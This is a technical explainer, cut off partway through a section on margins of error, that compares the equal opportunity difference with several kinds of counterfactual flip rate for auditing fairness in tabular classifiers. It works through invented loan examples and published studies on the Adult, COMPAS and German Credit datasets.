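# Equal opportunity difference and counterfactual flip rates: do group and individual fairness measures agree on tabular data?

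## What the two measures count

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A bank can use one to accept or reject loan applications, and US courts have used one called COMPAS to estimate which defendants will commit another crime. The data are often tabular, with one row per person and one column per feature, such as age, income or number of earlier offences. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether classifiers disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race whose influence someone wants to test.

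*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of fairness measures in computer science alone at more than twenty. Group measures compare a rate, such as the rate of acceptance, between groups. Individual measures compare the decisions that similar people receive. The equal opportunity difference is a group measure and the counterfactual flip rate is an individual one, and an audit may report both for the same classifier. They measure different quantities, so a low value of one does not imply a low value of the other. A dozen invented loan applications are enough to show this.

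### Twelve loan decisions

Suppose six men and six women apply for a loan, and the bank knows who would repay, even (unrealistically) among those it rejects. An auditor runs every application through the bank's classifier a second time, switching only the entry for sex.

| Applicant | Group | Label | Decision | Decision with sex switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | repaid | accept | accept |
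| 2 | man | repaid | accept | accept |
| 3 | man | repaid | accept | reject |
| 4 | man | repaid | reject | reject |
| 5 | man | defaulted | accept | reject |
| 6 | man | defaulted | reject | reject |
| 7 | woman | repaid | accept | accept |
| 8 | woman | repaid | accept | reject |
| 9 | woman | repaid | reject | accept |
| 10 | woman | repaid | reject | reject |
| 11 | woman | defaulted | reject | accept |
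| 12 | woman | defaulted | reject | reject |

People with the favourable label, here "repaid", count as qualified, whether or not the label is accurate. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts. It is three out of four for men and two out of four for women. The equal opportunity difference is one group's true positive rate minus the other's. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points in favour of men.

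The flip rate is the share of people whose decision changes when their group changes. The decision changes for applicants 3, 5, 8, 9 and 11, so the flip rate is five out of twelve, or 42%.

In symbols, let $A$ be the protected attribute (1 for men, 0 for women), $Y$ the label (1 for qualified) and $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 for accept). Then

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\ Y=1)$$

$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = \mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0$$

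$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{Y}_i \neq \hat{Y}'_i\right]$$

where $\hat{Y}'_i$ is the decision on person $i$ after the change of group, and the bracket contributes 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

The last formula does not define what it means to change someone's group. The auditor above changed a single column, which gives a column-swap flip rate. A causal flip rate also updates the features that the attribute affects, and a matched flip rate compares each person with a similar member of the other group. The three rates can differ widely for the same classifier, so a flip rate is hard to interpret unless its author states which kind it is.

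### Where the measures come from

The older idea is the individual one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and they made the phrase exact. Take a distance $d(x, y)$ that states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. Let the classifier $M$ assign each person a probability of each outcome. Fairness then requires

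$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

for every pair, where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. In a yes-or-no decision, with the simplest choice of $D$, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of acceptance by at most ten percentage points. Applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance.

The proposal by Dwork and colleagues depends on the distance metric, and they acknowledged that justifying one is among its hardest parts. They suggested that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

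In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) avoided the problem by using the label instead. They criticized demographic parity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group whatever the labels. A bank could meet that requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Demographic parity also rules out a classifier that predicts repayment perfectly if the groups repay at different rates.

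Hardt, Price and Srebro propose two fairness conditions. Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the same false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people it accepts. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. The equal opportunity difference measures how far a classifier is from meeting this second condition.

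Both conditions are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious. They depend only on the label, the group and the decision, so an outsider can check them without seeing the features or the code. The same paper shows that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations, even when one seems intuitively fair and the other does not. The label, the features and the group can depend on one another differently in two such situations and still produce identical statistics.

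The word "counterfactual" came in with Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. On their definition a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the decision that a person would receive if the attribute took the value $a'$ while everything it does not cause stayed put. For someone with features $x$ and group $a$, the definition requires

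$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=1 \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}=1 \mid x, a)$$

for every other group $a'$. It compares probabilities because nobody observes all the background factors that shape a person's features. Features that the attribute does cause move with it, and for that reason the definition needs a causal model. It is a condition that a classifier meets or fails. A causal flip rate turns it into a quantity by counting the people whose decision changes.

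The term "counterfactual fairness" has since gained a second meaning. Google's *Fairness*, a machine learning teaching page, uses it for the simpler requirement that two examples identical in everything but group receive the same prediction. In an audit, "counterfactually fair" may refer to either requirement, and the simpler one is much easier to satisfy.

### The Themis scores

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that computes both a group score and an individual score for a classifier. Themis treats the classifier as a black box, generates inputs for it and records its outputs.

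The group discrimination score is the highest group acceptance rate minus the lowest. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of older applicants do, the score is 10%. The score is calculated without true labels, so it is a demographic parity difference, not an equal opportunity difference.

The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the output, so it is a column-swap flip rate. Unusually, it covers every possible input by default, including combinations of features that no real applicant has. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou call a score "apparent" when it covers only a chosen subset of inputs, such as a bank's actual customers.

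The running example is an imaginary program, LOAN, that decides on applicants who are either green or purple. Suppose it rejects a purple applicant whom it would have accepted as green, and does the reverse to another applicant. The two flips cancel in the group score, which stays at zero. LOAN could also accept a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The acceptance rates are equal even though the program treats the groups differently. If savings have the same distribution in both groups, 21% of applicants would get a loan only as purple (0.3 × 0.7) and another 21% only as green.

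In this second case, the equal opportunity difference depends on whether savings are related to repayment. If savers repay more often than others, LOAN accepts a larger share of the qualified green applicants than of the qualified purple ones, so the difference is not zero. If savings have no bearing on repayment, both true positive rates are 30% and the difference is zero, as the group score was.

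LOAN can also produce a gap with no flips. If it decides on income and savings alone, and older applicants have more of both, it lends to a larger share of older applicants even though changing the age on an application never changes the result. A classifier that does not receive the protected attribute as an input is called an unaware model. Income and savings are proxy features here, meaning inputs that carry information about the protected attribute.

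Galhotra and colleagues proved that the group score cannot exceed the causal score when both are computed over all possible inputs. In that set, every combination of the other features occurs equally often in each group, so any difference in acceptance rates must come from combinations where changing only the group changes the decision. The guarantee does not extend to real populations, which lack that balance, as the older savers show.

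Most pairs of group and causal scores were close when Themis tested twenty versions of eight systems. A notable exception was a decision tree for the Adult income data, modified by its designers to avoid discriminating by gender. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%. A modified naive Bayes classifier scored 35.20% on the group measure and 34.50% on the causal one, although by the theorem the exact group score cannot exceed the exact causal score. Themis estimates both scores from random samples, so sampling error probably explains the discrepancy.

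### Labels, people and direction

The equal opportunity difference requires a label for each person it covers, while the flip rate requires no labels but does require running the classifier again. An outside researcher with court records can therefore compute an equal opportunity difference for a secret algorithm, but not its column-swap flip rate. A bank testing a model before launch can compute the flip rate but not the equal opportunity difference, because it has no repayment data yet. Missing group data also limit comparisons of individuals less than comparisons of groups. Google gives the example of an admissions dataset that records group membership for only 6% of candidates, where an auditor cannot compute group rates but can still compare matched pairs.

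The two measures also depend on different applicants. Applicants 5 and 11 in the table defaulted. They account for two of the five flips, but removing them would not change the equal opportunity difference. Applicants 4 and 10 are qualified, but the classifier rejects them whatever their sex, so they lower their groups' true positive rates without adding to the flip count.

Only the equal opportunity difference shows which group the classifier favours. A difference of 0.25, taken as the men's rate minus the women's, means that qualified men are approved more often than qualified women. The flip rate of 42% counts flips in both directions equally. Four of the five flips in the table favour men, but applicant 8 gets her loan as a woman and would lose it as a man. To find a direction, an auditor has to subtract the flips that favour one group from those that favour the other.

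The sign of the equal opportunity difference depends on the software. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.equal_opportunity_diff* ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value indicates bias against the group the user enters first. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, compares an "unprivileged" group with a "privileged" one and would return −0.25 for the twelve applicants if women are the unprivileged group. Fairlearn, a Python library, subtracts the smallest true positive rate from the largest, so it returns 0.25 regardless of which group has the lower rate.

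### Two meanings of "EOD"

Many papers abbreviate "equal opportunity difference" as EOD, but many others use EOD for the equalized odds difference, which also includes the false positive rates. Confusing the two can change the result a lot. Among the twelve applicants, the classifier accepts one of the two men who defaulted and neither of the two women who did, so the gap in false positive rates is 0.50, twice the gap in true positive rates.

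Authors also disagree on how to combine the two gaps. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* takes the larger. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) averages the signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute gaps, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value for the twelve applicants |
|---|---|---|
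| Equal opportunity difference | gap in true positive rates | 0.25 |
| Equalized odds difference, Fairlearn | larger of the two gaps | 0.50 |
| Equalized odds, *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* | average of the two gaps | 0.375 |
| Equalized odds violation, Le Quy and colleagues | sum of the two gaps | 0.75 |

The term "equalized odds difference", used without qualification, is best kept for the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. The equal opportunity difference can be no larger than this value, so an equalized odds difference of 0.05 guarantees that the true positive rates lie within five percentage points of each other. A high value does not show that qualified people are treated unequally, because the gap may be entirely in the false positive rates. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson,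 Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fairness corrections across 44 datasets and reported equalized odds and demographic parity differences, so its results do not isolate the equal opportunity difference.

### The standard datasets

Most comparisons use a few public datasets. Adult comes from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021). The COMPAS data cover defendants whom the software scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and German Credit covers bank customers from 1973 to 1975. Simson and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on these three, citing contrived tasks, noisy data and coding mistakes. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still includes all three among its 36 datasets, and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses them with only one other,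 a survey of medical care.

The counts below come from *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*. Percentages give the qualified share of each group.

| Dataset and task | Rows | Protected attribute | Qualified people in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: does the person earn over 50,000 dollars a year? | 48,842 | sex | men 9,918 of 32,650 (30.4%); women 1,769 of 16,192 (10.9%) |
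| Adult | 48,842 | race | white 10,607 of 41,762 (25.4%); non-white 1,080 of 7,080 (15.3%) |
| German Credit: is the customer a good credit risk? | 1,000 | sex | men 499 of 690 (72.3%); women 201 of 310 (64.8%) |
| German Credit | 1,000 | age | over 25: 590 of 810 (72.8%); 25 or younger: 110 of 190 (57.9%) |
| COMPAS: does the defendant avoid reoffending within two years? | 5,278 | race | Caucasian 1,281 of 2,103 (60.9%); non-Caucasian 1,514 of 3,175 (47.7%) |
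| COMPAS | 5,278 | sex | men 2,137 of 4,247 (50.3%); women 658 of 1,031 (63.8%) |

Studies of Adult treat earning over 50,000 dollars as the favourable label, and only 24% of the people in the dataset are "qualified" in this sense. A flip rate over all of Adult therefore describes mainly the other 76%, who cannot affect the equal opportunity difference. In German Credit, 70% are qualified, so the two measures cover much the same people, but the test sets are small. A study that holds back 30% of the rows for testing has about 60 women with good credit, so one changed decision moves their true positive rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

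Row counts differ between versions of the same dataset. Le Quy and colleagues keep 45,222 rows of Adult after dropping those with missing values, while the version in the corpus of Simson and colleagues has 32,560. The two-year COMPAS file has 7,214 rows before cleaning and 6,172 after the usual filters, compared with 5,278 in the table, so two papers that report results on COMPAS may not cover the same defendants. Other datasets that recur in this literature, listed here with their protected attributes, include Bank Marketing (45,211 clients of a Portuguese bank; age), Credit Card Clients (30,000 people in Taiwan; sex) and Law School (20,798 US students; sex and race).

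In COMPAS, the favourable outcome for a defendant is a prediction of no further crime, so the qualified defendants are those who did not reoffend. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* instead codes reoffending as the positive label. The "true positive rate" is then the share of reoffenders whom the classifier flags, which equals one minus the false positive rate as defined here. If software computes an "equal opportunity difference" from these labels, the result is the gap in false positive rates with its sign reversed, and it does not measure how the classifier treats defendants who did not reoffend.

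## Choosing what to change when a person's group is changed

To compute a flip rate, an auditor has to construct a second version of each person or find someone to stand in for it. In an example from the Adult task in *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024), a test record describes a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship entry is "husband". The classifier predicts that he earns over 50,000 dollars, which is the favourable outcome. Changing only his sex to "female" makes the prediction unfavourable. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well makes it favourable again. Whether he adds to the flip rate therefore depends on whether the auditor treats the second edit as part of changing his sex.

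### Swapping one column

A column swap changes only the protected attribute, so it tests whether the classifier responds to that attribute directly, and it needs only a second run of the classifier. An unaware model, which doesn't take the protected attribute as input, therefore has a column-swap flip rate of exactly zero, even if it relies heavily on proxy features.

In Adult, swapping sex can also produce unrealistic records, because the relationship column contains values such as "husband", "wife" and "unmarried". Swapping a married man's sex, for example, produces a female husband. Adult contains practically no such records, so a classifier has almost no training data on which to base its prediction for one.

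Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, measured how closely columns depend on one another using mutual information, which is zero for unrelated columns. In Adult, the mutual information with sex is 0.27 for relationship and 0.12 for marital status. The highest possible value for sex is about 0.64, given the proportions of men and women, so the relationship column alone removes about two fifths of the uncertainty about a person's sex. Race is less closely related to other columns, and its highest value is 0.10, with native country. In COMPAS, no pair of columns exceeds 0.05.

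Dahal and Kacker also searched each dataset for combinations of values that regularly occur together, and used these as constraints to check the edited rows. In COMPAS, more than 99% of rows satisfied the constraints after a swap of race or sex. In German Credit, only 45% satisfied them after a swap of sex, even though sex had a mutual information of at most 0.04 with any other column. The swap may break patterns involving several columns, which a pairwise measure does not detect. But some of the other 55% may have violated the constraints before the swap, and the published results do not include a figure for the original rows.

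Yu and colleagues drew 100 Adult test cases at random and hand-adjusted the entries related to the group column. Among cases where the adjusted record left the decision unchanged, swapping the group column alone flipped it in 20.4%. Among cases where the adjusted record changed the decision, the column swap failed to flip it in 27.5%. The errors go in both directions, so a column-swap flip rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the adjusted rate.

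The adjustments involve judgement. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to construct female counterparts for a male record, and the results varied a lot. Some students thought a separated person could still be a husband or wife, and some objected to changing the country of origin.

As a compromise, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes the protected attribute and any entry that logically has to change with it, such as "husband" to "wife". This repairs the impossible rows without a causal model, but leaves open whether the man's female counterpart would be married at all. In *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority* (2020), a neural network generated opposite-sex counterparts for Adult records, and the most prominent change was from "husband" and married to "unmarried" or "wife". The only logical requirement is that she is not a husband. The statistics of the dataset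 also make an unmarried counterpart plausible, and a classifier that favors married people will treat her differently from a married one.

### German Credit does not identify women

A swap also requires a column that records the group correctly. German Credit has no such column for sex, because the original file combines sex and marital status in a single variable. Researchers usually separate the two. Le Quy and colleagues split the variable into two columns. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) grouped its codes by sex, which gave 310 women and 690 men, with default rates of 35.2% and 27.7%. The counts given earlier for this dataset use the same interpretation of the codes.

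That reading is wrong. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of the data in 2019, and UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) explains the error. Single men share a code with women who are not single, so sex "cannot be recovered from the variable", and the 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men. The code table also does not list widows in any female category.

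Because of this defect, neither measure provides evidence about sex. A column swap exchanges two mixed categories, and the equal opportunity difference compares the same two. Age has its own column, so it is a safer choice for this dataset.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the original file reverses the codes for foreign-worker status, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. An equal opportunity difference computed from the reversed codes has the wrong sign. The reversal doesn't affect an unsigned column-swap flip rate, because swapping the two labels doesn't change which decisions are compared.

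### Recomputing a person with a causal model

A causal flip rate replaces case-by-case repairs with a model of what the protected attribute affects. The model has a graph of causes and effects, an equation for each feature, and background variables that stand for everything else that makes people differ. Kusner and colleagues use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Abduction:** infer the person's background variables from the observed data.
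2. **Action:** set the protected attribute to its other value.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the features that the attribute affects, with the background variables held fixed.

The auditor then runs the classifier on the recomputed person. For the cleaner, suppose that weekly hours follow the invented equation

$$\text{hours} = 36 + 6A + U$$

where $A$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. He works 80 hours, so his background term $U$ is 38. Setting $A$ to 0 gives 74 hours. Another equation has to decide what becomes of "husband". The classifier might then receive a wife who works 74 hours a week, and a cut-off at 75 hours would be enough to flip the decision. Often the data do not pin down $U$ exactly. Abduction then yields a range of possible values with probabilities, and the result is a probability of a flip.

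Unlike a column swap, this procedure can find discrimination through proxy features, so the two can give opposite results. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from whether someone drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

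The numbers in this example are invented. A driver's preference for red is $X = 2A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of the group and $U$ is aggressiveness. The insurer charges a higher price when predicted risk exceeds 2. The table shows the case of a group member with $U = 1$, and therefore $X = 3$.

| Model | Actual prediction | Column swap ($A=0$, $X=3$) | Causal change ($A=0$, $X=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
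| Uses race: risk = $X - 2A$ | 1, normal price | 3, higher price: flip | 1, normal price: no flip |
| Unaware: risk = $X$ | 3, higher price | 3, higher price: no flip | 1, normal price: flip |

The model that uses race subtracts race's effect on car colour, so its prices depend only on aggressiveness, but it fails the column-swap test. The unaware model passes the test even though it overcharges the driver for a colour preference linked to race.

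Kusner and colleagues also proved that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Such a classifier has a causal flip rate of zero. Which features qualify depends on the causal graph, so an error in the graph leads to an error in the flip rate.

### Counting flips by direction

Subtracting flips towards rejection from flips towards acceptance gives the net flip effect. Some studies instead report two switch rates with different denominators. The positive switch rate (PSR) is the share of rejected people who switch to acceptance, and the negative switch rate (NSR) is the share of accepted people who switch to rejection. If $r$ is the share of people whom the classifier rejects, then

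$$\text{flip rate} = r \cdot \mathrm{PSR} + (1-r) \cdot \mathrm{NSR}$$

In the earlier example of twelve loan applicants, two of the six rejected applicants switch to acceptance (33%) and three of the six accepted ones switch to rejection (50%). Because equal numbers were accepted and rejected, the flip rate is the average of these two rates, 42%. When a classifier accepts few applicants, the negative switch rate can differ greatly from the flip rate. If a bank accepts 10 of 1,000 applicants and five of the ten switch to rejection, the negative switch rate is 50%, but those flips add only half a percentage point to the flip rate.

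The net flip effect over all twelve applicants is (2 − 3)/12, or −8%, which is misleading because a pooled total cancels gains against losses. A classifier that favours men produces gains when women are changed to men and losses when men are changed to women. Among the women, two gain and one loses, a net effect of +17%. Among the men, two lose and nobody gains, a net effect of −33%. Both effects indicate an advantage for men, so an auditor should compute the net flip effect separately for each group.

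### When nobody knows the causal graph

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, and an auditor rarely knows which is right. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) measure how much the choice of graph matters. They resample the training data repeatedly and run an algorithm that proposes causal graphs for each sample. They fit equations to every graph, compute the switch rates, and use the spread of the results to form an interval. An analyst can also rule out some links in advance, such as one in which a person's job causes their age.

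Their first experiment used synthetic data with a protected attribute and two features. The table gives the positive switch rate of a single unaware logistic regression under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the graph | Average positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature causes the attribute | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| The attribute does not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
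| The attribute does not affect the second feature | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Its column-swap flip rate is always zero, but its causal switch rate ranges from almost zero to more than half, depending on the analyst's causal assumptions.

The COMPAS experiment covered 6,150 Black and white defendants and three classifiers, none of which received race as an input. Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex do not cause one another and that nothing in the criminal record causes them. These assumptions reduced the number of candidate graphs from 1,061 to 352. A "positive" prediction here means reoffending, so a positive switch harms the defendant.

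| Classifier | White defendants who switch to "will reoffend" if Black | Black defendants who switch to "will not reoffend" if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

Each percentage covers only defendants who originally had the opposite prediction. The intervals in brackets are narrow, and for gradient boosting they have zero width to one decimal place. They reflect disagreement among the candidate graphs but leave out other sources of error, such as nonlinear effects or an unrecorded common cause of two features, which the method assumes does not exist.

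On Adult, again with unaware classifiers, the audit's conclusion depended on the causal assumptions. Without restrictions on the graphs, the audit indicated no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. After Valério and colleagues ruled out causes of age, native country, race and sex, it indicated unfairness to women with high confidence. Yet disagreement among the graphs rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The restriction had removed links that the algorithm proposed consistently but that made no sense, such as a cause of someone's sex. Without such restrictions, a narrow interval can therefore come from graphs that share the same error.

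The Adult results also list 29 distinct classes of graph under the restriction, apparently a misprint, since ten resamples can produce at most ten. The switch rates are a separate calculation, but an auditor would want to rerun the experiment before relying on its results.

### Matching people across groups

A matched flip rate doesn't need a causal graph, and it can pick up the effects of proxy features in an unaware model. However, it requires choosing a distance measure, a problem that Dwork and colleagues also acknowledged in their definition of individual fairness.

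Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building machine learning models, offers a simple version. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* takes each member of the disfavoured group, finds the $k$ most similar members of the favoured group and compares the predictions. The result is

$$FT = \frac{F^+ - F^-}{n_d}$$

Here $F^+$ counts disfavoured people with an unfavourable outcome whose neighbours had a favourable one, $F^-$ counts the reverse, and $n_d$ is the size of the disfavoured group. The metric runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the disfavoured group does worse than its neighbours.

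Despite its name, the metric measures the net effect of flips. Suppose the last column of the loan table gave the decision on each woman's nearest male neighbour. Two rejected women would have accepted neighbours and one accepted woman would have a rejected neighbour, so $FT$ would be (2 − 1)/6, or 0.17, even though the decision flipped for half of the women. A value of zero can mean that no decisions flipped or that many flipped in equal numbers each way.

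For the cleaner in the Adult example, the nearest neighbour may be a poor comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses a common distance that averages the differences over all columns. The difference in a numeric column is divided by the column's range, and the difference in a categorical column is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. Almost no woman is recorded as a husband, so a wife is no closer to him on the relationship column than an unmarried woman is. His match could be an unmarried female cleaner with similar hours, and a flip might then reflect her marital status.

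Nearest-neighbour matching can also use the same man as the comparison for many women. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids this by using optimal transport, which pairs up entire groups, to minimise the total squared distance between partners. If the groups are equally large, every woman gets a different man. The women whose decisions differ from their partners' form the "flipset". *FlipTest* divides this set into $F^+$ and $F^-$, but with the opposite meanings to Amazon's. Its $F^+$ contains the women who are accepted while their male partners are not.

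One-to-one pairing creates an exact link to group measures. A pair with two acceptances or two rejections adds nothing to the gap between the groups. Every other pair adds one acceptance to one side. If an auditor pairs only qualified women with qualified men, and there are $n$ of each, then

$$\frac{|F^-| - |F^+|}{n} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}$$

The net flip effect among qualified women therefore equals the equal opportunity difference, whichever man each woman is paired with, but the unsigned flip rate depends on the pairing. In the loan example, the bank accepts three of four qualified men and two of four qualified women. One pairing produces one flip, a flip rate of 25%. Another produces three flips, two favouring men and one favouring women, a flip rate of 75%. The net effect is 25% in both cases.

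Exact pairings are also unstable. Black and colleagues drew a hundred samples of 500 points and found that a given point's partner changed drastically between samples. They preferred to train a neural network to convert a record from one group into a plausible record from the other, with a penalty for large changes. The network also makes errors: when they mapped a distribution to itself, which should produce no flips, 167 points flipped one way and 148 the other, a noise level of about 3% by their estimate. Small flip rates from this method are therefore hard to tell from zero. Adult is a demanding case because its categories must first be converted into separate columns. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) uses 35 columns besides sex.

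FlipTest did well at finding a known bias. Black and colleagues used Chicago police data on the risk of involvement in a shooting to build a classifier that relied on age and narcotics arrests. Narcotics arrests correlate with race. The classifier rated 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had a white counterpart whom it rated as low risk. Only four people flipped the other way. Matching only people whose true label was low risk gave 499 flips against Black people and none in their favour. Swapping only the race column would have produced no flips, because the classifier did not use race.

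A second test, on synthetic hiring data, examined a model trained to hire men and women at equal rates. The women it favoured over their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women it disfavoured. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the hiring rates but still reveal a subgroup that the model disadvantages.

A matched flip does not prove discrimination. In the Chicago data, the white people labelled high risk were nearly all young, while the Black people with that label varied more in age. The method therefore had to pair some older Black people with young white people, and the classifier rated only the younger partner as high risk. Such pairs account for at least some of the 102 flips in favour of Black people. Black and colleagues would let someone who knows the field decide whether a classifier may use age.

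### Testing neighbourhoods instead of single pairs

Both causal and matched flips can depend on a single comparison close to the classifier's threshold. Counterfactual situation testing, the method of Alvarez and Ruggieri, compares two neighbourhoods of similar people instead. For a woman who claims discrimination, it computes her male counterfactual from a causal model. In their invented loan data, a woman with a salary of 35,000 dollars and a balance of 7,048 has a male counterfactual with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The method then collects the $k$ women most similar to her and the $k$ men most similar to the counterfactual, and subtracts the men's rejection rate from the women's. A positive difference counts as potential individual discrimination.

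By this definition, counterfactual fairness and individual discrimination do not imply each other. Suppose the bank rejects both the woman and her male counterfactual, so there is no causal flip. If it also rejects all 15 women around her but only ten of the 15 men around the counterfactual, the difference is 33 percentage points and the test finds discrimination. In the opposite case, the bank's decision flips between the woman and her counterfactual, but it rejects eight of the 15 people in each neighbourhood, so the test finds none. The argument is sound, but it concerns only one claimant at a time, and it works because the two tests use decisions about different people.

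Alvarez and Ruggieri compared the methods on data from 21,790 US law school applicants. They imposed an admission rule based only on grades and test scores, so the rule's column-swap flip rate is zero. The table counts the non-white applicants and the women whom each method, using neighbourhoods of 15, flagged as discriminated against.

| Method | Non-white applicants | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Situation testing, which uses neighbours of the person's actual record | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) |
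| Causal flips from rejection to acceptance | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 286 (8.2%) | 99 (1.0%) |

The causal model yields seven times as many cases as ordinary matching for race, but fewer for sex. The count also depends on neighbourhood size. With 250 neighbours instead of 15, counterfactual situation testing flags 503 non-white applicants. Nobody knows which applicants really faced discrimination, so a higher count does not show that a method is better.

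### Whether race or sex can be switched at all

A causal flip rate compares a person with a version of the same person from another group. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that such a comparison may be incoherent, using race as their main example. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists see race as a product of history and power, so it cannot be varied separately from the social relations that give it meaning. Race is easy to isolate only if it is a biological property, a view that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated. They think similar arguments apply to gender.

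They also object that the counterfactual person is vague. "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" may be true of one imagined version of Nora and false of another, and no neutral standard determines which version is most similar to her. The same problem arises for the cleaner, whose female counterpart might work 80 hours or 74 and might be married or single.

Kusner and colleagues had suggested answering the first objection by varying the perception of race instead of race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of what people perceive. That reply seems too quick, because a researcher can send employers identical CVs under different names and observe a difference in their answers without first settling what race is.

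A column swap has a still simpler defence, because it tests the model and not the person. Whether a program's output changes when one entry changes is a fact about the program under any theory of race or sex. This defence supports the narrow claim that "the bank's program uses the sex entry", but not the claim that "this woman would have got the loan as a man". It does not make the program's output for a female husband informative. It also does not extend to causal flip rates, which depend on what a person's hours or income would have been. The column swap is the only test that escapes the objection, but it always returns zero for an unaware model, because such a model does not use the swapped column.

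Matched flip rates compare two people instead of switching one person's group, but it is still unclear who counts as a match. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate this with Clara, a researcher and mother whose university denied her tenure after she had published 12 papers. Mike was also denied tenure with 12 papers, while Vincent received it with 18. Clara has no case if Mike is the right comparison, but Vincent may be the fairer one if motherhood reduced her output by about six papers. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann had argued that comparing otherwise identical people ignores how race shapes the rest of their lives, and she largely rejects causal models of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept her criticism of identical comparisons but conclude that the other features should be adjusted too. They do not claim that Vincent is always the better choice.

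Data can help estimate how much motherhood reduces the number of papers a researcher publishes, but it can't determine whether a tenure committee should compensate for that reduction. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask anyone who uses counterfactuals to state which view of the social category they adopt, whom they consulted about it and why they keep the other features fixed. A published causal graph gives part of the reason for keeping those features fixed, but it doesn't show which view was adopted or who was consulted.

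## Estimating both measures with their margins of error

Both measures are estimated from a sample of people, usually a held-out test set, so another sample would give different values. An auditor who finds a large equal opportunity difference and a small flip rate has to rule out chance before concluding that the measures disagree. On the standard datasets, the equal opportunity difference varies much more from sample to sample than the flip rate does.

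### The error in a gap between two true positive rates

A true positive rate is a proportion, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, depends on the number of qualified people. If a classifier accepts a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ qualified men and a share $p_0$ of $n_0$ qualified women, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

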